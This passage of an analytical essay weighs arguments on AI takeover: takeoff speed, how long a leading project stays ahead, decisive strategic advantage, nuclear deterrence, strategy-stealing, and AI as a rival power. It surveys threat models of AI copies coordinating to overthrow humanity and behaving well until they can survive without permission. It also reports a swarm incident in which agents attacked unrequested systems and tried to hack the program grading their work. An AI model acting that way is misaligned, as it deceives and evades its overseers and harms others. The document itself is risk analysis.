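R might well rise, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Benthall adds an argument about prediction, which most intelligent behaviour depends on. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can be at most perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which comes from the outside world. So a system that only rewrites its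 own code will eventually stop getting better at prediction.

This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent in isolation, but it is weaker against a system that can buy chips and run experiments, as AI companies already do. It also doesn't establish how far today's systems are from the limits, and a great deal could happen before they reach them.

### What has happened to AI research so far

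The crossover is harder to reach than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, illustrates this with Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time. Its next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Only a product that did most of Google's work would produce strong feedback.

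An AI system that can write code and run experiments comes much closer to being such a product, because AI researchers spend much of their time on that work. As these systems improve, they can take over more of the research, so O rises with I.

It is harder to observe whether R rises too, and the best evidence is the overall pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. From then until mid-2026 the best score rose in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the speed-up itself to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and the laboratories' greater use of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. This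 change of method could explain the speed-up without any feedback from AI.

During those two years, spending on chips rose steeply and AI systems took over more of the work, so O must have grown a lot. If the index still rose by the same amount each year, R grew about as fast as O, at least measured in index points, which is Benthall's case.

The best score was about 162 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's brief of November 11. That is a gain of about 12 points in five months, whereas the earlier trend would have produced about 6.

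Five months is a short time, and heavier spending could explain the jump as well as AI feedback could. The units are also a problem, because a straight line on an index can conceal exponential growth in whatever the index measures. On the earthquake magnitude scale, for example, each extra point means about 32 times as much energy. With those reservations, the evidence favours a middle case in which AI research keeps getting harder, but the effort going into it has lately grown faster than the difficulty. That is enough to accelerate progress, but not yet enough to produce the explosion in Bostrom's example.

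### How long leaders have stayed ahead

A project can race away from human ability and still have a rival right behind it. To estimate how large the gap might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
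| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

Three of the gaps are under half a year and the other three are between three and five years. Gaps used to be far longer. China, for example, kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and these two spied on each other constantly. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a better comparison for AI, since nobody has to build a factory to copy them. Academics discovered the central ideas of public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers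 had known them since the early 1970s, but outsiders didn't learn of this lead until later.

Bostrom concludes that in a takeoff of days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. In a takeoff of many years or decades, several projects would go through it side by side. In a takeoff of intermediate length, projects may overlap and the leader may still get far ahead, because growth speeds up during the takeoff. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The leader ends up with an overwhelming advantage even though their takeoffs overlapped for six months. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes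 the top and starts downhill.

The same lead therefore gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If progress runs at 30 times its old pace, a three-month lead equals seven and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could be the difference between two generations of weapons. The leader keeps this large advantage for as long as it stays ahead, but if its rivals are also moving at the faster pace, it has three months to use what it has today before they have it too.

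Copying the leader shortens its lead, but Bostrom doubts that this always works. A follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, and switching to a better method can take months even for a rival watching closely. Larks, commenting on Grace's guide to the next chapter, didn't see why switching would take so long, since a government that could monitor the leader that well could simply run the leader's code. Another commenter, DanielFilan, replied that the follower might take a while to realise that its own approach was going to lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware.

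An AI running its own project might also leak fewer secrets than people do. Employees quarrel, take bribes and leave for competitors, but Bostrom argues that the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own. This would help only once the system was in charge of its own development. Before then, thousands of people at the company would know roughly how it works.

### The case for a slow and crowded takeoff

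Paul Christiano argued in a dissenting contribution to Grace's reading guide that new technologies hardly ever let a small group overpower everybody else. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually gains more by selling the technology than by keeping it. In war, the technology may stay within one country or alliance, but then the alliances grow until only a handful are left. On this view, anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs to explain why.

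Christiano thought a sudden jump in productivity was the only serious candidate for putting one team far enough ahead. He estimated in 2014 that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world, and even then it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Larger budgets have since weakened his argument, because a company that spends $100 billion a year on AI would need a jump of only 100 times to reach the same level.

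Grace doubts that one project could get far ahead before the crossover. Most of a project's improvement then comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar speed. To get far ahead, the project would have to produce more useful inputs for itself than the rest of the world produces for it. Interest and funding alone may not achieve that. In renewable energy, where government funding rose sharply around 1980, Grace found surprisingly little relation between the funding and measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines.

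The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in a long debate with Yudkowsky and again in a review of Bostrom's book. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he finds it implausible that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He also asks why earlier tools that helped people make better tools never set off an explosion. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart planned to use computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself, but his laboratory did not get far ahead of the rest of the world.

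One reply to Hanson is that every earlier tool needed a person to use it, so the speed of human thought always limited progress. A system that can do research unaided removes that limit, but another may take its place. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose criticism Grace also reports, thinks faster thinking wouldn't speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Training runs take weeks and chip factories take years to build, however clever their designers are.

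One argument for a sudden jump looks weaker now than when Bostrom made it. He thought that a newly human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet or by moving to much more hardware. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asked why developers wouldn't have used such easy gains on the way to human level. In practice, developers trained today's language models on a large part of the internet while the models were still far below human ability, and they already run them on some of the largest computers in the world.

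### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and tried to show that one project might win anyway. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the original Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating everyone else combined. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead should shrink from 30 years to between three years and about four months, and technology companies quite often have leads of that size.

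Critics had told Kokotajlo that such a lead would require one project to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. He answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if it discovers only a small share of the total. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its secrets to survive, since rich parent companies had funded unprofitable AI laboratories for years. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a DSA, even in Christiano's kind of future.

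A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he described a flaw he had noticed in the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that nobody else has.

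By Kokotajlo's own reckoning, a DSA required a 30-year lead at the old pace of progress, or 3,000 ideas. The leader is 300 ideas ahead. Measured in years, faster progress has shortened both the lead it needs and the lead it has by the same factor, so the leader is no closer to a DSA than before.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own ideas. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If each project keeps all its ideas to itself, the cars stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows as they speed up. In that case, a three-year lead does become worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. But if 90 percent of the leader's ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly,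 and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

One reader told Kokotajlo that the correction only adjusted the details. He disagreed, and said that it led "to something close to the opposite conclusion", because the more widely the takeoff is spread among projects, the more strongly this effect works against a DSA. He still thought that a company responsible for about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull away from the others and win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it.

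The two of them ended up closer to agreement than they began, and their remaining disagreement is largely over the factual question of how much AI progress happens in secret inside one organisation. The leading laboratories now keep many of their methods to themselves, which helps the leader, but they also hire each other's staff and study each other's products, which helps the others catch up.

### Catching up by theft, copying and sabotage

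Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that there may be no threshold that gives whoever crosses it first a decisive advantage over everyone else. People who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world often imagine such a threshold, but if AI improves through a series of levels, a one-level lead might never be enough to defeat a rival. A decisive strategic advantage might require, for example, reaching level 30 while competitors are still at level 15.

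This objection is a useful correction to the idea of a finishing line, but it is weaker if growth is very fast. In Bostrom's example, a rival that starts six months behind is many levels behind by the end. The objection is strongest against the belief that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive no matter how fast growth is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could get 15 levels ahead, because followers have several ways to catch up. They can copy a model by distillation, training their own system on the answers that the leader's system gives to paying customers. They can also steal the model. AI companies in 2025 were generally at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where the highest level means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A government that expected a rival to dominate it could also sabotage or bomb the rival's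 data centres.

Distillation, theft and government attack all have limits. Distillation works only on models that a company offers to the public. A thief needs the chips and the skill to run a stolen model and improve it, and by then the leader may have a better one. A government will attack only if it knows that it is about to lose. Theft also does less to prevent an AI takeover than to prevent one country from dominating another. If the stolen system is misaligned, the thief's copy is too, and the two copies might not oppose each other.

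Large leads could still open up if companies can use AI to improve their algorithms and each improvement makes the next one easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that possibility, but leave open how likely a sufficiently large lead is.

### The gaps in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that, up to mid-2026, no later model had led for nearly as long, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier trend, but by November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

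Users' preferences provide similar evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using chess-style ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. With a gap of that size, voters would choose the top company's answer over the fourth company's only about 53 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the index discussed above, because casual users may not notice differences that matter a great deal in research.

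Behind the leaders, the gaps are somewhat larger:

- **Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. On December 3, 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public offer.
- **Chinese models** have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and never less than four, as Epoch AI found in comparing the two countries.

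These leads are a matter of months, and at today's pace of progress no public lead is close to the one Kokotajlo thought necessary. A lead of a few weeks or months would be decisive only if the leader's own growth became much faster than it is now, as it does after the crossover in Bostrom's example.

Public scores also leave out unreleased models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap between closed and open models is probably larger than the measured one. The same applies to the gaps between the laboratories. Two companies can tie in November with the models they sell while one of them is well ahead with a model it uses only for its own research. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go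 quiet" in this way early in the takeoff. If one did, its rivals might be as unaware of its lead as the academics of 1976 were of the British cryptographers' work.

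## Whether a lead in intelligence becomes power over everyone else

To gain a DSA, a company or AI system that raced ahead in secret would still have to turn its lead in ability into control over people who have armies, police forces and the power to shut down data centres. There are two main accounts of how it might do so. In one, an AI system is so much more capable than anyone else that it wins any contest it enters. In the other, AI systems no smarter than people become so numerous that together they are more powerful than humanity.

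### Winning by superior ability

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power. A system that is far better than everyone else at one of them has what he calls a "cognitive superpower":

- **Intelligence amplification** is improving AI systems, including itself.
- **Strategizing** is making long-range plans that overcome intelligent opposition.
- **Social manipulation** is getting people and institutions to do what it wants.
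- **Hacking** is finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems.
- **Technology research** is inventing and developing new technology, including weapons.
- **Economic productivity** is doing work that earns money.

One of these abilities can lead to others. A system that excels at AI research can give itself the other five, and a system that excels at making money can pay for the computers it needs. But the list defines each superpower by its results, so it isn't evidence that intelligence produces them. A system that could outmanoeuvre every government would be dangerous, but it is uncertain whether greater intelligence would let a system do that.

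Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, denies that humans became powerful through individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from other continents. Bob owes his power to thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and to institutions such as banks that let huge numbers of strangers cooperate. On this account, an AI that was only as clever as one person, and had no society to draw on, would achieve about as much as Alice.

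An AI twice as clever as anyone alive would not have technology twice as good, because one mind adds almost nothing to the technology that everyone shares. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. Intelligence also doesn't bring overwhelming success within a society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

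Grace allows for exceptions. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, then the first AI to solve a 10 has surpassed all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematicians. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating with one another, the abilities she thinks made humans powerful. Her objection is therefore strongest against a single system that is slightly smarter than the smartest person.

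Grace also argues that what people can do with their talents depends on what society allows them to do, such as own property, sign contracts or hold office. This applies to much stronger AI systems too. If an AI's owners collect everything it earns, its work makes them rich without giving it any wealth of its own. This protects people only as long as they keep such rights to themselves, and they may choose to grant them to AIs.

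### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run a great many copies.

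Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The training budget would then pay for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time, which is about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. It equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research on using that hardware more efficiently, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

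The figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky chose values that fit an arrival date of around 2036, and says that the report's central values would give even more copies. The result depends heavily on the ratio of the computation needed to train the system to the computation needed to run a copy. If developers found a way to train the system with 10^28 calculations, and running each copy took as much computation as before, the computing power used for training could run only 3 million copies. Developers have a strong reason to look for such a method, because 10^30 calculations would have cost around $10 trillion at 2021 prices.

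A newer estimate has fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people, which is not far from Karnofsky's total. Amodei adds that the copies may often have to wait for the physical world to respond.

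Much of Grace's objection does not apply to millions of systems that share what they learn, since together they amount to a society. Grace says the outcome probably depends on the total mental work AI systems do. They could not take over if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. Karnofsky's starting population is much closer to the lower end of that range, and most of its work would go into what its owners wanted. It could threaten people only if it grew and a large part of it worked for itself.

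The AI systems would also have to act together. For the sake of argument, Karnofsky assumes that they "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He uses the same assumption to answer people who expect AI systems in different hands to keep each other in check. If the systems all side with one another, he says, what matters is the strength of AIs against the strength of humans. That is true, but the argument then depends on the systems taking the same side, and the fact that there are many of them doesn't show that they would.

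Two common objections are that AI systems have no bodies and that people could unplug them. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. These humans could earn money, recruit allies and operate machines from a distance, so people would be right to worry about them. He accepts that the threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder. But by then businesses and armies might depend on AI everywhere, and the systems could behave well until they had secured enough resources to survive without permission.

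### From ideas to factories

James Fodor, a critic of takeover scenarios, complains that they skip the steps between being intelligent and being in control, such as making scientific progress. Academics publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet science has not clearly sped up. Fodor infers that something other than the supply of clever people often holds it back, such as a lack of good data. AlphaZero mastered Go in about a day by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a scientist can't use the same method to discover how a disease works.

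The figures on papers could also mean that science might have slowed down a great deal without more researchers, because easy discoveries run out. AI systems would also exchange ideas much faster than people do, and good predictions can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes that biologists used to work out slowly in the laboratory.

Fodor's point about production is harder to answer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to full-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. If two-thirds of the F-35's fifteen years went on thinking and meetings, a team that could think infinitely fast would still have needed five years to build, test and correct the aircraft. New weapons also need rare materials and skilled workers, which are hard to gather in secret, and an untried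 plan may fail for reasons that no simulation included.

AI developers lead one another by only a few months, so rivals would catch up before a five-year project was finished unless AI could shorten the physical work too. A system that waited might avoid this problem by letting people build what it needs. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI in charge of large numbers of robots, and perhaps weapons, because they will benefit from doing so. Fodor's objection is therefore strong against a takeover within weeks by a system that starts with nothing, but much weaker against one that comes after decades of automation.

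Fodor argues that leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and accomplishments, which an AI speaking through a screen would lack. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and one that relied on bribes could have its money frozen. Fodor also doubted in 2022 that an AI would learn social skills at all. That doubt looks dated, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human conversation and now talk to people all day. But commanding the loyalty of an army takes much more than talking well to individuals.

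### Swarms on the internet

A cyberattack avoids most of these delays, because software needs no factory and spreads in seconds. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns about misaligned swarms of AI agents, prompted by an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and that had nothing to do with its task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned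 and more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei sees unreleased models, but his worry is conditional and he gives no calculation behind the dates. The incident offers some support for Karnofsky's assumption about coordination, since the agents worked together on attacks without instructions to do so. Even so, the swarm Amodei describes would not have a DSA. Hundreds of billions of dollars is under 1 percent of what the world produces in a year, and the people affected would still have their armies. The greater danger is what might follow, since Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

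### Winning battles and getting one's way

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a brilliant military AI would win easily (*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Perry World House, 2025). Armies avoid being predictable, so their opponents can't be sure which plan will work. This limits how much intelligence helps. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a genius wins no more often than anyone else against an opponent who chooses at random, which is a third of the rounds on average.

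Commanders who outwit a strong enemy usually take a great risk to do it. In 1940 the German army deceived the Allies about its main line of attack and came through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had noticed sooner, they could have encircled the German army. An AI might have found the same plan, but carrying it out would still have been a gamble.

Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots. Today's systems solve very hard problems but fail at simple ones, and an enemy would search for those failures and exploit them. Better systems will presumably fail less often, but an opponent in war can keep steering a system towards the cases where it does fail, so one with a good average record could still fail often. New weapons also provoke countermeasures, some of them crude. In Ukraine, both sides use electronic jamming and nets against drones. He thinks AI could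 gain the most in cyberwar, but even there it has no reliable way into a critical system disconnected from outside networks.

Military victory is also different from political control. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda would not turn victory into control, because no message, however well worded, makes people act against their core interests. People who suspected a machine had written it might resist even harder.

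In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn argues that having the best AI brings victory only if two conditions hold. The AI must provide a particular advantage over an opponent, and the leader must have a "theory of victory", a plan for turning that advantage into the desired result while the opponent tries to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some contests. In others it may help substantially, make hardly any difference or even do harm, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and the opponent's countermeasures. A lead may also be too small or too brief to matter.

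Lohn describes six theories of victory, including cooperation, where everyone gains, and denial, which stops opponents from reaching their own goals. The takeover argument relies on another of the six, dominance, where the stronger side enforces its will and the weaker side can do little about it. Dominance is the most demanding kind of victory, and the failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan show how hard it is to achieve. But those failures are weaker evidence that an AI would fail if it had no use for people to rule over.

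### Nuclear deterrence

A state with nuclear weapons can ruin an enemy that is stronger in every other respect. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say the threat of such ruin was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. Anyone who wanted to dominate the world would have to overcome other states' second-strike capabilities.

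Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined whether AI could help a country defeat a second strike, meaning an enemy's nuclear retaliation after being attacked. They discussed their work with Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. They see three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut communications between leaders and their forces, or build defences that stop missiles in flight. AI might help with each, for example by combining data from thousands of sensors to find submarines or missile trucks.

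The attacker needs near certainty because a single failure could be ruinous. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each submarine, the figure rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing many cities. The attacker would also have to deal with missile silos, trucks and bombers at the same moment.

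An attacker also can't test a first strike on the real target without starting the war, though it can run simulations and hold exercises. A trial cyberattack on the enemy's command network could reveal the flaw it exploits and prompt the enemy to fix it. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. To order a strike, the president would have to risk the country on that claim without being able to prove it beforehand.

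The defender can cheaply add to these doubts by building decoys, hiding trucks under netting, moving them at night or playing recordings of submarine noise underwater. Submarines are also hard to find because the oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and the vessels can be so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

The defence works less well if AI improves faster than the defender can respond. Winter-Levy points out that the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for a period during the Cold War. A country could gain a similar temporary advantage without warning if AI let it make better use of intelligence it already collects, because its rivals might not notice. They would have more time to respond to anything that required millions of new sensors or a large missile shield. Even in a fast takeoff, Winter-Levy expects the laws of physics and the slowness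 of military institutions to remain obstacles.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another as long as second-strike forces survive, and that it will remain extremely hard for an attacker to be certain of destroying those forces. They don't treat this as guaranteed, and they think a very fast takeoff deserves more study. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undo the nuclear balance. The two positions are compatible, because a lead of a few months gives little reason to expect a safe first strike, while the gap of many technological generations that Shulman imagined might make one possible.

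This reasoning about states applies only partly to a misaligned AI. Deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values. An AI might not care about cities, though it would need power stations and chip factories, which a nuclear war would probably destroy. It might also be less cautious than a president and attack with only a 60 percent chance of success. If copies of the AI were running in data centres all over the world, including the defender's own, the defender would also have trouble finding a target for its missiles. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong obstacle to an AI that attacks openly on behalf of one country, but they offer little protection against an AI that gradually gains influence inside every country at once.

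### Copying the AI's strategy

Humanity might also have powerful AI on its own side. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) gives the popular form of this reply in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he expects that people could fight back against a hostile AI with "comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs", among other tools.

Paul Christiano worked out a more careful version in 2019, called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI could use a similar one. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that same strategy.

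Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with equally capable aligned AI control the rest. Divide the resources into 100 equal shares, with the unaligned AI owning one. If some plan would turn its 1 percent into 5 percent, the owners of the other 99 shares can follow the same plan. The 100 shares can't all grow to 5 percent of the total, so the plan no longer gives anyone an advantage. If every share does equally well on average, the unaligned AI still ends up with about 1 percent.

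The assumption gives alignment researchers a definite target, which is to build aligned AI that is as capable as unaligned AI. If they succeed, people should be able to keep roughly the share of influence they have now. The assumption also shows what would have to go wrong for people to lose that share.

The most obvious way that copying an unaligned AI's strategy could fail is that aligned AI might not exist, or might be much less capable. People would then lack an AI able to carry out the strategy, and their own AI systems might even side with the unaligned AI. People also can't copy a strategy that the unaligned AI keeps secret until it succeeds.

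Some strategies are not worth copying because they destroy things instead of acquiring them. People need food, clean air and a working society, while an AI might need only electricity and machines. If an AI threatened to release a disease, people could not protect themselves by threatening the same, because a disease would not harm it, and they might have to give in.

People may also be unwilling to do what the strategy requires. Suppose the unaligned AI reinvests nearly everything and its resources grow by 5 percent a year, while people spend more on enjoying life and their resources grow by 2 percent. Even without any fighting, the AI's share of total resources would rise from 1 percent to about 4 percent after 50 years and about 77 percent after 200.

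The best strategy for gaining influence might also be too complicated for any person to understand, and owners who approve only what they understand would fall behind. Christiano answers that an aligned AI should do what its owner would want after careful reflection, including keeping the owner in control. It could then use methods the owner doesn't understand. But the owner would have to trust the AI's judgement about what staying in control means, and some people will trust systems that don't deserve it.

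The calculation also assumes that the owners of the 99 percent never waste resources fighting one another. But these owners are governments and companies with conflicting aims, and an unaligned AI could gain by helping some of them against the rest.

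## The assumption that AI would be a rival power

People who plan to use their own AI systems against a hostile one are thinking as states do when another state grows strong enough to threaten them. In international relations, a peer competitor is a state able to challenge the leading power in every area. American defence planners adopted the idea after the Cold War, when the United States had no such challenger and they wondered where one might come from.

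*The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001) models how the "hegemon", the dominant global power, might interact with a "proto-peer", a state that could become its peer. The study was done for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American military. The hegemon can try to slow the proto-peer's growth or change its intentions. If the hegemon is too confrontational, it may make an enemy of a state that would have stayed neutral, and if it is too conciliatory, it may help a competitor grow.

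According to a draft encyclopedia article by the Wikipedia user Jasonkwe, RAND defines a peer as a state or group of challengers with the power and motivation to confront the United States worldwide for a sustained period. The challenge must be strong enough to leave the outcome in doubt even if the United States uses its resources well. Because a peer must be motivated to confront the United States, nobody applies the term to allies such as Britain and France. The draft adds that some writers count a state as a peer even if it could beat the United States only in its own region.

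A country can be dangerous without being a peer. Dobbins, Shatz and Wyne (2018), in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*, argued that Russia was a well-armed rogue state that could subvert the international order but never hope to dominate it. China, whose economy was nearly eight times the size of Russia's in 2017, could aspire to dominate it. They considered Russia the more immediate threat but China a much greater one in the long run. The AI swarm that Amodei fears would be a rogue in this sense.

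### How the idea carries over to AI

In the takeover argument, AI is the rising state and humanity is the hegemon, a contest that Benthall found in the background of Bostrom's argument. Intelligence is the measure of power here, as population, wealth and weapons are when analysts compare states. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the parallel explicit in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he imagines two powerful parties competing for scarce resources and applies political scientists' theories of war to them.

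The rival-power picture is the assumption that AI is a separate, unified party with its own lasting aims, competing with humanity. It breaks down into five assumptions:

1. AI is a separate party, distinct from any human group.
2. It acts as one.
3. Its aims concern the state of the world.
4. Those aims last.
5. It can do without human support.

Each of these is normally true of a state, so people who reason about states seldom have to defend them, but each needs an argument when applied to AI.

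### Is AI a separate party?

AI systems have no territory of their own. They run in data centres that companies own, on land that governments control, and they mostly work for groups of people who compete with each other. Matthew Barnett, whose four-step version of the takeover argument was described earlier, expects this to continue, with people, companies, AIs and groups of AIs all competing and no clear line between an aligned side and a misaligned one.

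When a commenter asked Barnett about the European conquest of Africa and the Americas, he answered that those were wars between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history. AI systems, by contrast, are being developed inside human institutions and will probably inherit many of them. This is a real difference, but a shared legal system doesn't prevent violence. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that they cause most war deaths. He suggests that people and AIs might relate like two ethnic groups in one country.

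Human decisions could also create the division between humans and AIs. Goldstein thinks the most likely arrangement may be that existing states keep AI systems as slaves, which would give the systems a powerful reason to rebel. Even AIs with nothing else in common would then share a legal status. A government that gave some AIs partial rights, or let them take part in politics, would make the division less clear again.

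### Would AI systems act as one?

Unity is the most disputed of the five assumptions, and Barnett's first objection to the takeover argument targets it. He observes that wealth among individuals, revenue among businesses and power among nations are very unequal, but that a single party rarely holds something like 80 percent of the total. In 2017, the United States had the largest economy in the world and produced about a quarter of world output. Barnett infers that a single AI is unlikely to become able to overpower everyone else, including all the other AIs.

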